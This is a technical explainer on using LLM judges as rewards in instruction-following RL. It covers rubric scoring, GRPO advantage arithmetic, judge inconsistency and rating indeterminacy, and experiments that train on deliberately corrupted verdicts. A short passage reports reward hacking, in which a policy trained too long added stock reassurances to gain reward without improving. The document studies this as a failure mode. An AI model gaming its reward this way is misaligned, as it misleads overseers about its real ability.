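# LLM judges as the reward in instruction-following training: ambiguous scores and their effect on learning

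## How a judge's verdict becomes a training signal

Developers teach large language models to follow instructions partly through reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a prompt. Each response receives a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make high-reward responses more likely. A short program can compute the reward for some tasks, but no such program exists for much of what people ask of a chatbot. For those requests, developers now often use a score from a second language model, called an LLM judge, as the reward.

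A judge's score can be ambiguous. The judge may give the same response different verdicts across calls, it may misjudge every response of a certain kind in the same way, or the instruction may have more than one fair reading. The harm to the policy depends partly on how training converts the verdict into a parameter update, because that calculation cancels some errors and amplifies others.

### What a program can and cannot check

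A verifiable reward comes from a program. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual cases: a pattern match checks a response's format, a comparison with the known answer checks a mathematics problem, and unit tests check code. These checks give the same result every time and are hard for a policy to exploit. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe attributes the large training runs behind recent reasoning models to this reliability, and adds that the method is limited to tasks with clear answers.

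The instruction "write a warm, brief apology to a customer whose parcel came late" is hard to check with a program. A program can check "brief" by counting words, but only after someone chooses a limit, which the instruction doesn't give. "Warm" is harder. If the program looked for the word "sorry", the policy would soon learn to overuse it. Comparing the response with a reference apology fails too, since two good apologies may share very few phrases. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about ROUGE and BLEU, two older metrics that measure a text's overlap with a reference answer, and calls a rule-based program for open-ended questions "extremely challenging" to devise.

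People can recognise a warm apology, but training needs too many scores for people to supply. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), an experiment on medical and professional questions, uses batches of 120 prompts with eight responses each. Each batch therefore has 960 responses, and each response needs a verdict on several criteria.

### From AI feedback to rubric rewards

The first influential form of this idea was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), which kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model's labels for harmlessness. The model read a conversation, two candidate responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random, and chose the response that fitted the principle better. One principle began, "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each option, collected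 182,831 such comparisons, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained a preference model on the combined data. The preference model's score was the reward, so the judge's verdicts affected the policy only indirectly.

They found that probabilities worked much better as labels than 0 or 1, so it helped to keep the judge's uncertainty in the label. They also found that when training ran too long, the policy began adding stock reassurances ("you are valid, valued, and cared for") to most of its answers to hostile prompts. This is reward hacking, in which a policy gains reward without getting better at the task.

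The name "LLM-as-a-judge" comes from Zheng and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to compare chatbots, not to train them. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, though they also found that it favored longer answers and whichever answer came first. That agreement rate made judges an accepted substitute for human raters. But it was measured on a fixed set of responses, while a policy in training keeps changing its responses in whatever direction the judge rewards.

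Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained one policy on human preferences and another on a language model's, then asked people to compare the results. On summaries, people preferred the AI-feedback policy to a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time, and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. When people compared the two policies directly, they tied. The paper also tested a version without a preference model, in which a language model rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training and the rating is the reward. This avoids a weakness of preference models, which learn from responses the policy wrote early on and become less reliable as its responses change. People preferred this version's summaries to the baseline's 74% of the time.

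A model can also judge its own responses. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues had Llama 2 70B write four responses to each prompt and score them out of five. The scores varied from call to call, so the researchers averaged three scores for each response. They then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and discarded pairs with equal scores. Over three rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% to 20.44% on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark judged by GPT-4. Both models are now out of date, but repeated scoring and discarding ties are still used.

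By 2025, researchers had turned to what the judge reads before it scores. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the judge a separate list of criteria for each prompt and used the resulting score as the reward on medical and scientific questions. Benchmarks such as HealthBench, in which physicians write the criteria for each medical conversation, already used such lists for evaluation, and Wolfe describes a gradual move toward more detailed judge prompts that no single paper started. *Rubrics as Rewards* added a simple method for training on these lists, and most recent experiments on judge rewards follow some version of it.

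### Overall scores, comparisons and rubrics

The simplest judge reward is an overall score, a single rating of the whole response. *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026) has a typical example: the model Qwen3-14B reads the prompt, the response and a reference answer, returns a number from 1 to 10, and the trainer rescales it to lie between 0 and 1. Lee and colleagues had a finer version. They took the probability $P(i)$ that the judge gave to each rating $i$ and used the expected rating,

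$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i),$$

again rescaled. If the judge puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8, the score is 7.4, where a single printed number would have hidden the doubt. In either version nobody can tell from the number whether the apology lost points for its tone or its length.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks the better one. Zheng and colleagues expected comparisons to catch small differences that separate scores miss, and expected separate scores to shift more when the judge model changes. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four responses to 120 for sixteen. A preference also doesn't give each response its own reward, which *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) gives as a reason to score responses one at a time. Bai and colleagues handled this with a preference model, and Yuan and colleagues used DPO, though Yuan and colleagues'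 pairs came from separate scores. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a method for long-form writing, instead computes rewards from a tournament among the responses to one prompt.

A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, usually with weights. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a formula combines the verdicts. In the version of Gunjal and colleagues the reward for response $\hat y$ to prompt $x$ is

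$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Division by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. A verifiable reward is the special case of one criterion that a program checks.

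Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls to avoid 0.9. A rubric for the apology might then have four criteria: it admits the delay (1.0), is warm (0.7), stays under 80 words (0.3) and avoids blaming the customer (0.9). A response that meets all of them except warmth scores 2.2 out of a possible 2.9, or about 0.76. If the judge was wrong about the warmth, that mistake lowered the reward by 0.24; a mistake about the length would have lowered it by 0.10. A rubric therefore limits how much one wrong verdict changes the reward, at least before the next stage of the arithmetic.

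The judge often assesses several criteria in one call. In *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026), it receives the question, the response and a numbered list of criteria, and marks each criterion true or false with a one-sentence reason. GPT-4o mini is the training judge, and the stronger GPT-5.4 is the reference judge, used to evaluate the finished policy. The separate reference judge matters because a high score from the training judge may only mean that the policy has learned what that judge tends to reward.

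Some uses of rubrics depart from the formula. Gunjal and colleagues also showed the judge all the criteria at once and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 10, with the rubric as guidance. HealthBench has negative weights for things a response should not contain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), separates "atomic" rubrics, whose items take a yes or a no, from "analytic" ones, in which the judge grades each dimension of quality on a scale.

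### The GRPO loop

Once every response has a reward, the training algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's parameters. Most recent experiments with judge rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems.

1. The trainer takes a prompt and samples $G$ responses to it from the current policy. These are the response group. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses; with judges, which are slower and cost more than a program, groups are smaller: 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, eight in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, four in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*.
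2. The judge scores each response, which gives the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$.
3. The trainer converts each reward into an advantage, the distance from the group's mean in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

4. Every token (word or piece of a word) in response $i$ receives the same advantage $\hat A_i$.
5. The trainer adjusts the parameters so that tokens with positive advantage become more likely in that context and tokens with negative advantage less likely.
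6. The updated policy writes new responses, and the loop starts again.

The fifth step has two brakes. For each token the algorithm maximises

$$\min\!\big(\rho\,\hat A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}},$$

averaged over the tokens of a response and then over the group. Here $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. The clipping removes any gain from pushing $\rho$ further than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in the direction that the advantage favours, so one batch cannot move the policy very far. The last term is a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy, and its strength is a matter of taste: *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, while *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* trains with effectively no penalty.

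An apology with one cold sentence gets a single score, so training makes the good sentences more or less likely along with the bad one. The policy can learn which part affected the score only over many groups of responses. If the judge writes a one-sentence reason for its score, the update doesn't use it.

### One wrong verdict

Suppose the policy writes four apologies, the first two warm and the last two curt, and the judge returns 1 for warm and 0 for curt. With correct verdicts, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. If the judge wrongly fails the second apology, the mean falls to 0.25 and the standard deviation to about 0.43, and the second apology's reward is now below the mean.

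| Verdicts | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Second response wrongly failed (false negative) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Third response wrongly passed (false positive) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| All failed | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The false negative does more than withhold credit. It pushes a good response down, exactly as hard as the two curt ones. The other three responses, about which the judge was right, also feel the effect: the first apology gets a stronger push up than it should, and the curt ones get off more lightly. (Some software divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation. The second row then reads +1.5 and −0.5, with the same signs.)

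Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how large the resulting update is. For rewards of 0 and 1, with $k$ of the $G$ responses accepted and the two brakes left aside, one prompt's update equals

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The terms $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that make the accepted and the rejected responses more likely, and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick had mathematics checkers in mind, but the identity holds for any pass-or-fail reward, including a judge's. In the example, $\sigma$ drops only from 0.50 to 0.43 when the judge errs. The policy update therefore has nearly the same multiplier but a partly wrong direction, and the mistake can't be detected from the multiplier.

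A single bad step matters little over thousands of groups, as long as the judge's mistakes fall on different kinds of response each time. Experiments with deliberately corrupted verdicts test whether they do.

### Only differences within a group count

As the fourth row of the table shows, the policy learns nothing from a prompt if the judge passes every response or fails every response, because all the advantages are zero. The advantages do not change when the judge adds the same amount to every score in the group. A judge that rates every apology two points too generously therefore does no harm, unless the scores hit the top of the scale and become equal. An error misleads the policy only if it affects responses in the same group differently. A judge's preference for long answers has no effect when four apologies are equally long, but it trains the policy to write longer ones once the lengths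 vary.

Groups in which every response gets the same reward are common. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is unanimous with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight responses and a success rate of 5%, that is about two groups in three. Bay and Yearick put the rate at 44% for groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems. Rubrics should produce fewer exact ties because they give partial credit. DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples others to replace them. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses this resampling in its rubric runs but leaves it off in a comparison run with pass-or-fail rewards, so that the stalled learning is visible.

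When a program checks the responses, a group with mixed scores contains a real difference between right and wrong, but a judge can produce mixed scores by mistake. Suppose all four apologies meet every item of the rubric above, and the judge wrongly fails one of them on warmth. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.76. The mistake lowers the fourth reward by only 0.24, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also small, so the advantages are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, the same as if the judge had given the fourth apology 0. A mistake about the 80-word limit, which has a weight of only 0.10, would produce the same advantages. The weights reduce the effect of an error only when the responses' scores also differ on other criteria.

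A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so the wrongly failed apology has an advantage of about −0.18 and the error stays in proportion to its weight. Discarding unanimous groups does not prevent the error, because the judge's mistake has made this group no longer unanimous.

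## Criteria with more than one right verdict

Two careful people can read some criteria differently and reach opposite verdicts without either being mistaken. The apology example excluded this possibility by assuming that each reply either was warm or was not, so the judge's verdict had to be right or wrong. When both verdicts are reasonable, it is unclear what would make a judge accurate, and the policy learns whichever reading the judge applies.

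### Ambiguity and vagueness

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguish two reasons a criterion can have more than one right verdict. An instruction is ambiguous if it gives too little information to settle on one interpretation, and vague if it doesn't make clear where the cutoff is. In their example of ambiguity, which a sentence of context would resolve, raters must decide whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer no, while a Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes.

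Context would not settle whether an apology is warm, because "warm" is vague. Most people would agree that an effusive apology is warm and a curt one is not, but they would disagree about apologies in between. A vague criterion therefore causes disagreement mainly over borderline responses, whereas an ambiguous criterion can also reverse the verdict on a response that clearly passes under one reading and clearly fails under the other.

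Guerdan and colleagues define the valid response set, $\mathcal{Y}_v$, as every answer that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead question, it contains both yes and no. A model's true accuracy is the probability that its answer $\hat Y$ is in this set, $P(\hat Y\in\mathcal{Y}_v)$. The usual check instead compares $\hat Y$ with a single "gold label" made by combining several people's ratings. In a simulation, this check underestimated true accuracy, and the gap grew with the share of items that had several right answers. If a judge matches the gold label on 80% of items, and 15% of items have two right answers, its true accuracy lies between 80% and 95%, depending on how many of the mismatches fall on those items.

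The same group's later work shows that an underestimate can cause the wrong judge to rank first. The underestimate would matter little if it lowered every judge's score equally, since the best judge would still rank first.

### How forced choices select the wrong judge

Before relying on a judge, a developer usually has people and several candidate judges rate the same sample of responses, then picks the judge that agrees with people most. Each person and each judge must give one answer per item, which Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a forced choice in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. When an item has several right ratings, they call the condition "rating indeterminacy". Instead of a single answer, they propose asking each rater for a response set, meaning every answer the rater finds reasonable.

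For a yes-or-no question, let $\theta_{\text{yes}}$ be the share of raters who accept only yes and $\theta_{\text{both}}$ the share who accept either answer. Let $f$ be the probability that a rater who accepts either one picks yes when forced to choose. Then

$$P(\text{picks yes})=\theta_{\text{yes}}+f\,\theta_{\text{both}},\qquad P(\text{accepts yes})=\theta_{\text{yes}}+\theta_{\text{both}}.$$

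Forced choices show how often raters pick each answer, but not each rater's response set, which is all the answers that rater considers reasonable. If half the raters pick yes, it may be that half accept only yes and the other half only no, or that all of them accept both answers and choose at random. The votes are the same in both cases, although the raters disagree completely in the first and not at all in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only when the task is "fully specified". To meet that condition, a yes-or-no question would need a third option, such as "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

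When a criterion has more than one right verdict, people and models break ties differently, which affects the choice of judge. A judge that accepts exactly the answers people accept can score poorly because it resolves doubtful items the other way when it must give a single verdict. Another judge can score well because its single verdicts match people's, even though it accepts different answers.

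The experiments used eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks from existing datasets, covering properties such as toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. The researchers then selected the top judge under each measure of agreement and tested it on two jobs: filtering out bad content and estimating how common a property is. The filter removes an item when the share of ratings that accept "toxic" reaches a threshold. The developer sets that threshold and so decides what happens to doubtful items, which a forced choice would leave to the raters' habits.

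On the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of the eight judges by agreement with forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh. Measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best judge, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In the published version, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine judges, and the largest loss was 31%. In an example in Guerdan's code repository for that version, the best judge, o3-mini, ranked fourth under forced choice.

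These figures depend on an assumption about which answers human raters would accept. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues modelled the human response sets with a parameter $\beta$, the probability that a rater who picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. At $\beta=0.3$, three in ten raters who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". On the toxicity task, they found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the best judge when $\beta$ is 0, but Mistral Small overtakes it once $\beta$ reaches 0.3. They didn't measure $\beta$ for humans, but they consider 0.3 plausible because the two judges closest to human ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Small, have values of 0.32 and 0.44. This is weak support, since they also argue that a model can match people's picks and still differ from them on which other answers are acceptable.

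A result on fluency is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on people accepting second answers. With the human $\beta$ set to 0, GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked first on one forced-choice measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error in that estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking failed because the judges accepted second answers at very different rates ($\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.53).

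The remedy requires little data. With both kinds of rating for only 100 items, the researchers could estimate how raters broke ties and choose judges almost as well as they could with complete response sets.

Guerdan and colleagues did not train a policy, but their argument applies to the choice of a training judge. A rubric forces the judge to mark a criterion such as "warm" true or false. If a developer picks the judge by its agreement with human labels that were forced in the same way, the policy will learn that judge's way of settling doubtful cases. A third option would show which cases are doubtful, but the developer would then have to decide what reward it earns. A fully specified criterion can still be a bad one. In the 2024 paper, Guerdan and colleagues describe a rule that marks a comment as derogatory if it contains any word from a fixed list. Every comment has one right answer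 under this rule, but a poor list makes the rule a poor test of whether a comment is derogatory.

### How often a judge repeats itself

A developer can also test a judge without human labels by giving it the same response several times and seeing whether its verdict changes. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) did this for overall scores in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*. They had 12 judge models score a preferred and a rejected response to each of 5,000 prompts, on scales of 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. Each judge scored each response ten times at temperature 0.7, where a model's output varies from call to call.

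When judges scored the same response repeatedly, the most consistent ones, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave their most frequent score 70–80% of the time. Others, including Llama 8B, did so 40–50% of the time. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) also studies how inconsistently judges score several text-generation tasks.

The scores were also bunched near the top of the scale. Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10, which led to many ties. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied 42.5%, and scored the rejected response higher in 7.4%. On the ten-point scale, ties fell to 27.1%, while correct rankings rose to 61.2% and incorrect ones to 11.7%.

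GRPO works badly when a judge's scores are both close together and inconsistent. Suppose four apologies are equally good, and the judge gives each its usual score of 8 with a probability of 75%. All four scores will be 8 in only about 32% of groups ($0.75^4$). In most of the others, the policy learns from score differences that don't reflect any difference in quality. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a one-point error can count as much as a large one.

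Girrbach and colleagues tested a method that Lee and colleagues had used, which computes an expected rating from the judge's probabilities instead of sampling a single score. For some judges, it raised average accuracy at picking the preferred response by up to five percentage points. The same input always gets the same rating, but a judge that overrates a response will still overrate it.

Verdicts on single rubric items can be much steadier. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on mathematics problems while a judge marks each rubric item as satisfied or not. When the same judge graded ten fixed solutions ten times each, its repeated verdicts agreed at a rate of 0.983.

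It would be a mistake to credit the whole difference to rubrics, because the two tasks differ in several ways:

- **The scale.** A ten-point scale has nine boundaries between neighbouring scores, and a yes-or-no item has only one. A judge that wavers between 7 and 8 changes its score from call to call, but might answer yes every time if asked whether the response is good.
- **The question.** One of the mathematics items checks whether a solution correctly expands a product to $xy+2+\frac{1}{xy}$. That leaves much less to interpretation than the overall quality of a chatbot's answer, and probably less than "is warm" would.
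- **The measure.** Girrbach and colleagues compared each score with the judge's most frequent one, while Xie and colleagues compared repeated verdicts with one another. If a judge gives an 8 three times in four and a 7 otherwise, it matches its usual score 75% of the time, but two of its scores match each other only 62.5% of the time. Measured in the same way, the gap between the two experiments would probably be wider.
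- **The sample.** Ten solutions to mathematics problems are few beside 5,000 varied prompts, and the judge models were different.

A rubric's total score is also less stable than the verdict on each item. The solutions that Xie and colleagues examined had about seven items each. If seven verdicts varied independently and each matched across two calls 98.3% of the time, all seven would match about 89% of the time. The total could change in about one repeat in nine, usually by the weight of a single item.

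### Three ways to read "brief"

Neither experiment tested criteria chosen because they can fairly be read in two ways. The small example below shows what such a criterion might do in training, based on the GRPO formula rather than on experimental results.

A company answers customers by both text message and e-mail, and its rubric has one criterion, "the reply is brief". That might mean under 50 words for a text message and under 150 for an e-mail, but the criterion doesn't specify which limit applies. The policy writes four replies to one prompt, of 30, 90, 120 and 200 words. The 30-word reply passes under both limits and the 200-word reply fails under both, but only the e-mail limit allows the other two.

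| Reading the judge applies | 30 words | 90 words | 120 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Under 150 words | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Chosen at random for each reply (average advantage) | +1.08 | 0 | 0 | −1.08 |

**The reading changes from call to call.** If the judge picks a reading at random each time, the 90-word and 120-word replies each pass half the time. Training may reward the 90-word reply and penalise the 120-word reply in one group, then do the opposite in the next. Over many groups these effects cancel, so the ambiguity acts as random noise, which repeated calls or more training data reduce. But only replies under 50 words pass every time, so training favours the stricter reading even though the judge applies it in just half its calls.

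**The judge's reading of the criterion changes from prompt to prompt.** If a prompt mentions a phone, for example, the judge may treat the replies as text messages and apply the 50-word limit to all four. If the developer meant 150 words, it wrongly fails both the 90-word and 120-word replies, and the errors are shared within the response group. Rerunning the judge won't help, because the prompt still mentions a phone.

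Shared errors can also be harmless. Suppose all four replies are between 50 and 150 words long. If the judge applies one reading to the whole group, the replies all pass or all fail, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. If the judge picks a reading at random for each reply, seven groups out of eight will have mixed verdicts, on average, and each of these will reward some replies over others arbitrarily. Experiments that deliberately corrupt verdicts test how noise shared within a group affects a policy.

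**The judge always applies the same reading.** If the judge always applies a 50-word limit and the developer meant 150, training lowers the probability of good 90- or 120-word replies in every group that also contains replies under 50 words. The policy learns to write fewer than 50 words. Extra judge calls or prompts won't remove this error because it is systematic. If the judge instead always allows 150 words and the developer meant 50, a 90-word reply passes, so training doesn't teach the policy to shorten it.

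Whether the last case counts as error depends on what the developer wanted. If either limit is acceptable, a judge that always applies the same one is not wrong, and it gives the policy a clearer signal than a judge that alternates. If the developer has a specific limit in mind, the simplest remedy is to write it into the criterion so that a program can count the words. This remedy doesn't work for a criterion such as "warm", which has no number to specify.

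### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

Repeated calls measure only the part of a judge's error that varies between calls, so an error that recurs every time looks the same as a correct verdict. For example, a judge that always applies the wrong word limit is perfectly repeatable, and so is one that passes every response.

Xie and colleagues measured the judge's repeatability and its agreement with people. Two of the researchers labelled 664 rubric items from 100 solutions that the policy wrote during training. The judge disagreed with their labels on 10.7% of the items, but with itself on only 1.7% of repeated verdicts. Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human labels, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76.

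The contrast is larger for another of the same judge's tasks, naming the solution step that each item concerned. Its repeated answers agreed at a rate of 0.997 but matched the human answers only 80.7% of the time. Most of the disagreements with the human answers must therefore recur from call to call, so averaging several scores, as Yuan and colleagues did, would leave them in the reward.

The human labels don't show how many of the disagreements are errors. The annotators had to mark each item as satisfied or not, so some disagreements may come from items on which both verdicts are reasonable. If the annotators also flagged the items for which they would accept either verdict, the developer could separate disagreements on these items from errors. Disagreements on flagged items would call for a clearer criterion, and the others would call for a better judge.

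## Training on deliberately corrupted verdicts

To measure how much a judge's mistakes harm a policy, researchers need to know which verdicts are mistakes. Nobody knows that for every verdict on an open-ended instruction, so several groups use tasks that a program can check. They change some of the program's verdicts on purpose, train a policy on the result, and test the trained policy with the unaltered program. Because they choose the errors, they can compare different kinds of error at the same rate. However, these tasks have known answers, unlike open-ended instructions, and the invented errors may not resemble a judge's.

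### Four ways to flip a verdict

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and three other models to write short Python programs. They used 374 problems for training and 90 for validation, all from MBPP, a collection of basic programming tasks with three unit tests each. The model being trained wrote 16 programs per problem, and each program's reward was the share of tests it passed. They chose code partly because a set of unit tests resembles a rubric.

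The verdicts for one problem form a grid with 16 rows, one per program, and three columns, one per test. Plesner and colleagues flipped verdicts between pass and fail with probability $p$, in four patterns. The table gives the final validation score at $p=10\%$, with the number of training runs in brackets. The score is the average share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for answers without a code block.

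| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean training) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| The whole grid | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
| One test, for all 16 programs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All three tests, for one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| Each verdict separately | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Each error pattern makes 10% of the verdicts wrong on average. When the errors affected all the programs in a group, Qwen3 8B lost at most 0.3 points (hundredths of the score). When they affected single programs or single verdicts, it lost two to three points, or about four to five when comparing each run's best score instead of its last. GLM4 9B also did worst when the errors affected single programs or verdicts. Most of these figures come from one or two runs, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

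The researchers tested the whole-grid pattern most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 8B at each noise rate. They averaged two fixed evaluations late in training to avoid picking out scores that were high by chance.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Difference from clean, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
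| 15% | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

Up to 20% noise, the average loss is under one point, and at 30% it is about two. The intervals are wide enough to allow a loss of nearly three points at 20%, and they cover only the variation between training runs on the same 90 problems. From 40% the loss is clear, but its size depends on the measure. The policy wrote correct programs less often, and the chance that a single program passes all three tests peaked at 0.756, against 0.814 with clean training. It could still write correct programs, since the chance that at least one of 16 passes all three tests peaked at 0.894 in both cases.

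A smaller test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, gave peak scores of 0.600 with clean rewards and 0.603 with 30% of groups flipped. Each setting was run only once, so this is only weak evidence that the result extends beyond code.

### Why a flipped group does so little harm

Flipping a whole group changes each reward $r_i$ to $1-r_i$. The group's mean $\bar r$ becomes $1-\bar r$, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ stays the same. The new advantage is therefore

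$$A_i'=\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\bar r)}{\sigma}=-\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}=-A_i.$$

If two warm apologies have advantages of +1 and two curt ones −1, a flip reverses all four signs and leaves the sizes alone. Since the flip happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i']=(1-p)A_i+p(-A_i)=(1-2p)A_i.$$

At 20% noise, the average update still points in the right direction but is 60% as strong as with clean verdicts. At 50% noise, it is zero. Each group's update is either entirely right or entirely backwards, but the researchers decide separately for each of the 48 problems in a batch whether to flip its verdicts, so many of the errors cancel.

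A push of 60% doesn't mean learning at 60% of the speed, because the optimizer rescales the updates and GRPO's clipping breaks the exact proportion once the policy has moved far enough within a batch. The experiment also departs from the formula because Plesner and colleagues never flipped the −0.25 penalty for a program without a proper code block. At 50% noise the policy could therefore still learn to format its answers, which may be why its score peaked at 0.599 on average, above the untrained model's 0.487, before it fell.

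All four patterns have the same expected reward, $p+(1-2p)r_i$, but errors in single programs do more harm, probably because GRPO compares rewards within a group. When all 16 programs pass every test, flipping the whole grid leaves their rewards equal and does no harm, but flipping single programs creates false differences, as an inconsistent judge does among equally good apologies. At 10% noise, this happens in about four out of five such groups ($1-0.9^{16}$). The problem should grow as the policy improves and more groups consist entirely of correct programs.

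An inconsistent judge that scores each response in a separate call produces the more harmful pattern. A judge that misreads a criterion the same way for every response to a prompt produces something closer to the milder pattern, in which one test flips for all 16 programs. But Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up again, whereas a judge tends to repeat its misreading of a prompt.

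### When learning reverses

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition for learning from random errors, including those with unequal rates of false positives and false negatives. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of good responses that the checker accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of bad responses that it accepts. Their difference is Youden's index,

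$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

A perfect checker has $J=1$. A checker that accepts good and bad responses equally often has $J=0$, and one that accepts bad responses more often has a negative $J$. If noise flips each of a perfect checker's verdicts with probability $p$, the checker accepts good responses with probability $1-p$ and bad ones with probability $p$, so $J=1-2p$, the same factor that reduced the advantage above.

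$J$ matters because it is the difference between the average reward of a good response and that of a bad one. Subtracting the group's mean doesn't change this difference, and dividing by the standard deviation turns it into $J/\sigma$ in a large group. Rad and colleagues treat training as a shift of probability between good and bad responses. In the simplest case, with one kind of each, the probability $b$ of a bad response changes over time as

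$$\frac{db}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ decides whether bad responses become rarer or more common. Its size affects only the speed. At $J=0.5$, training should take roughly twice as many steps to reach the same point.

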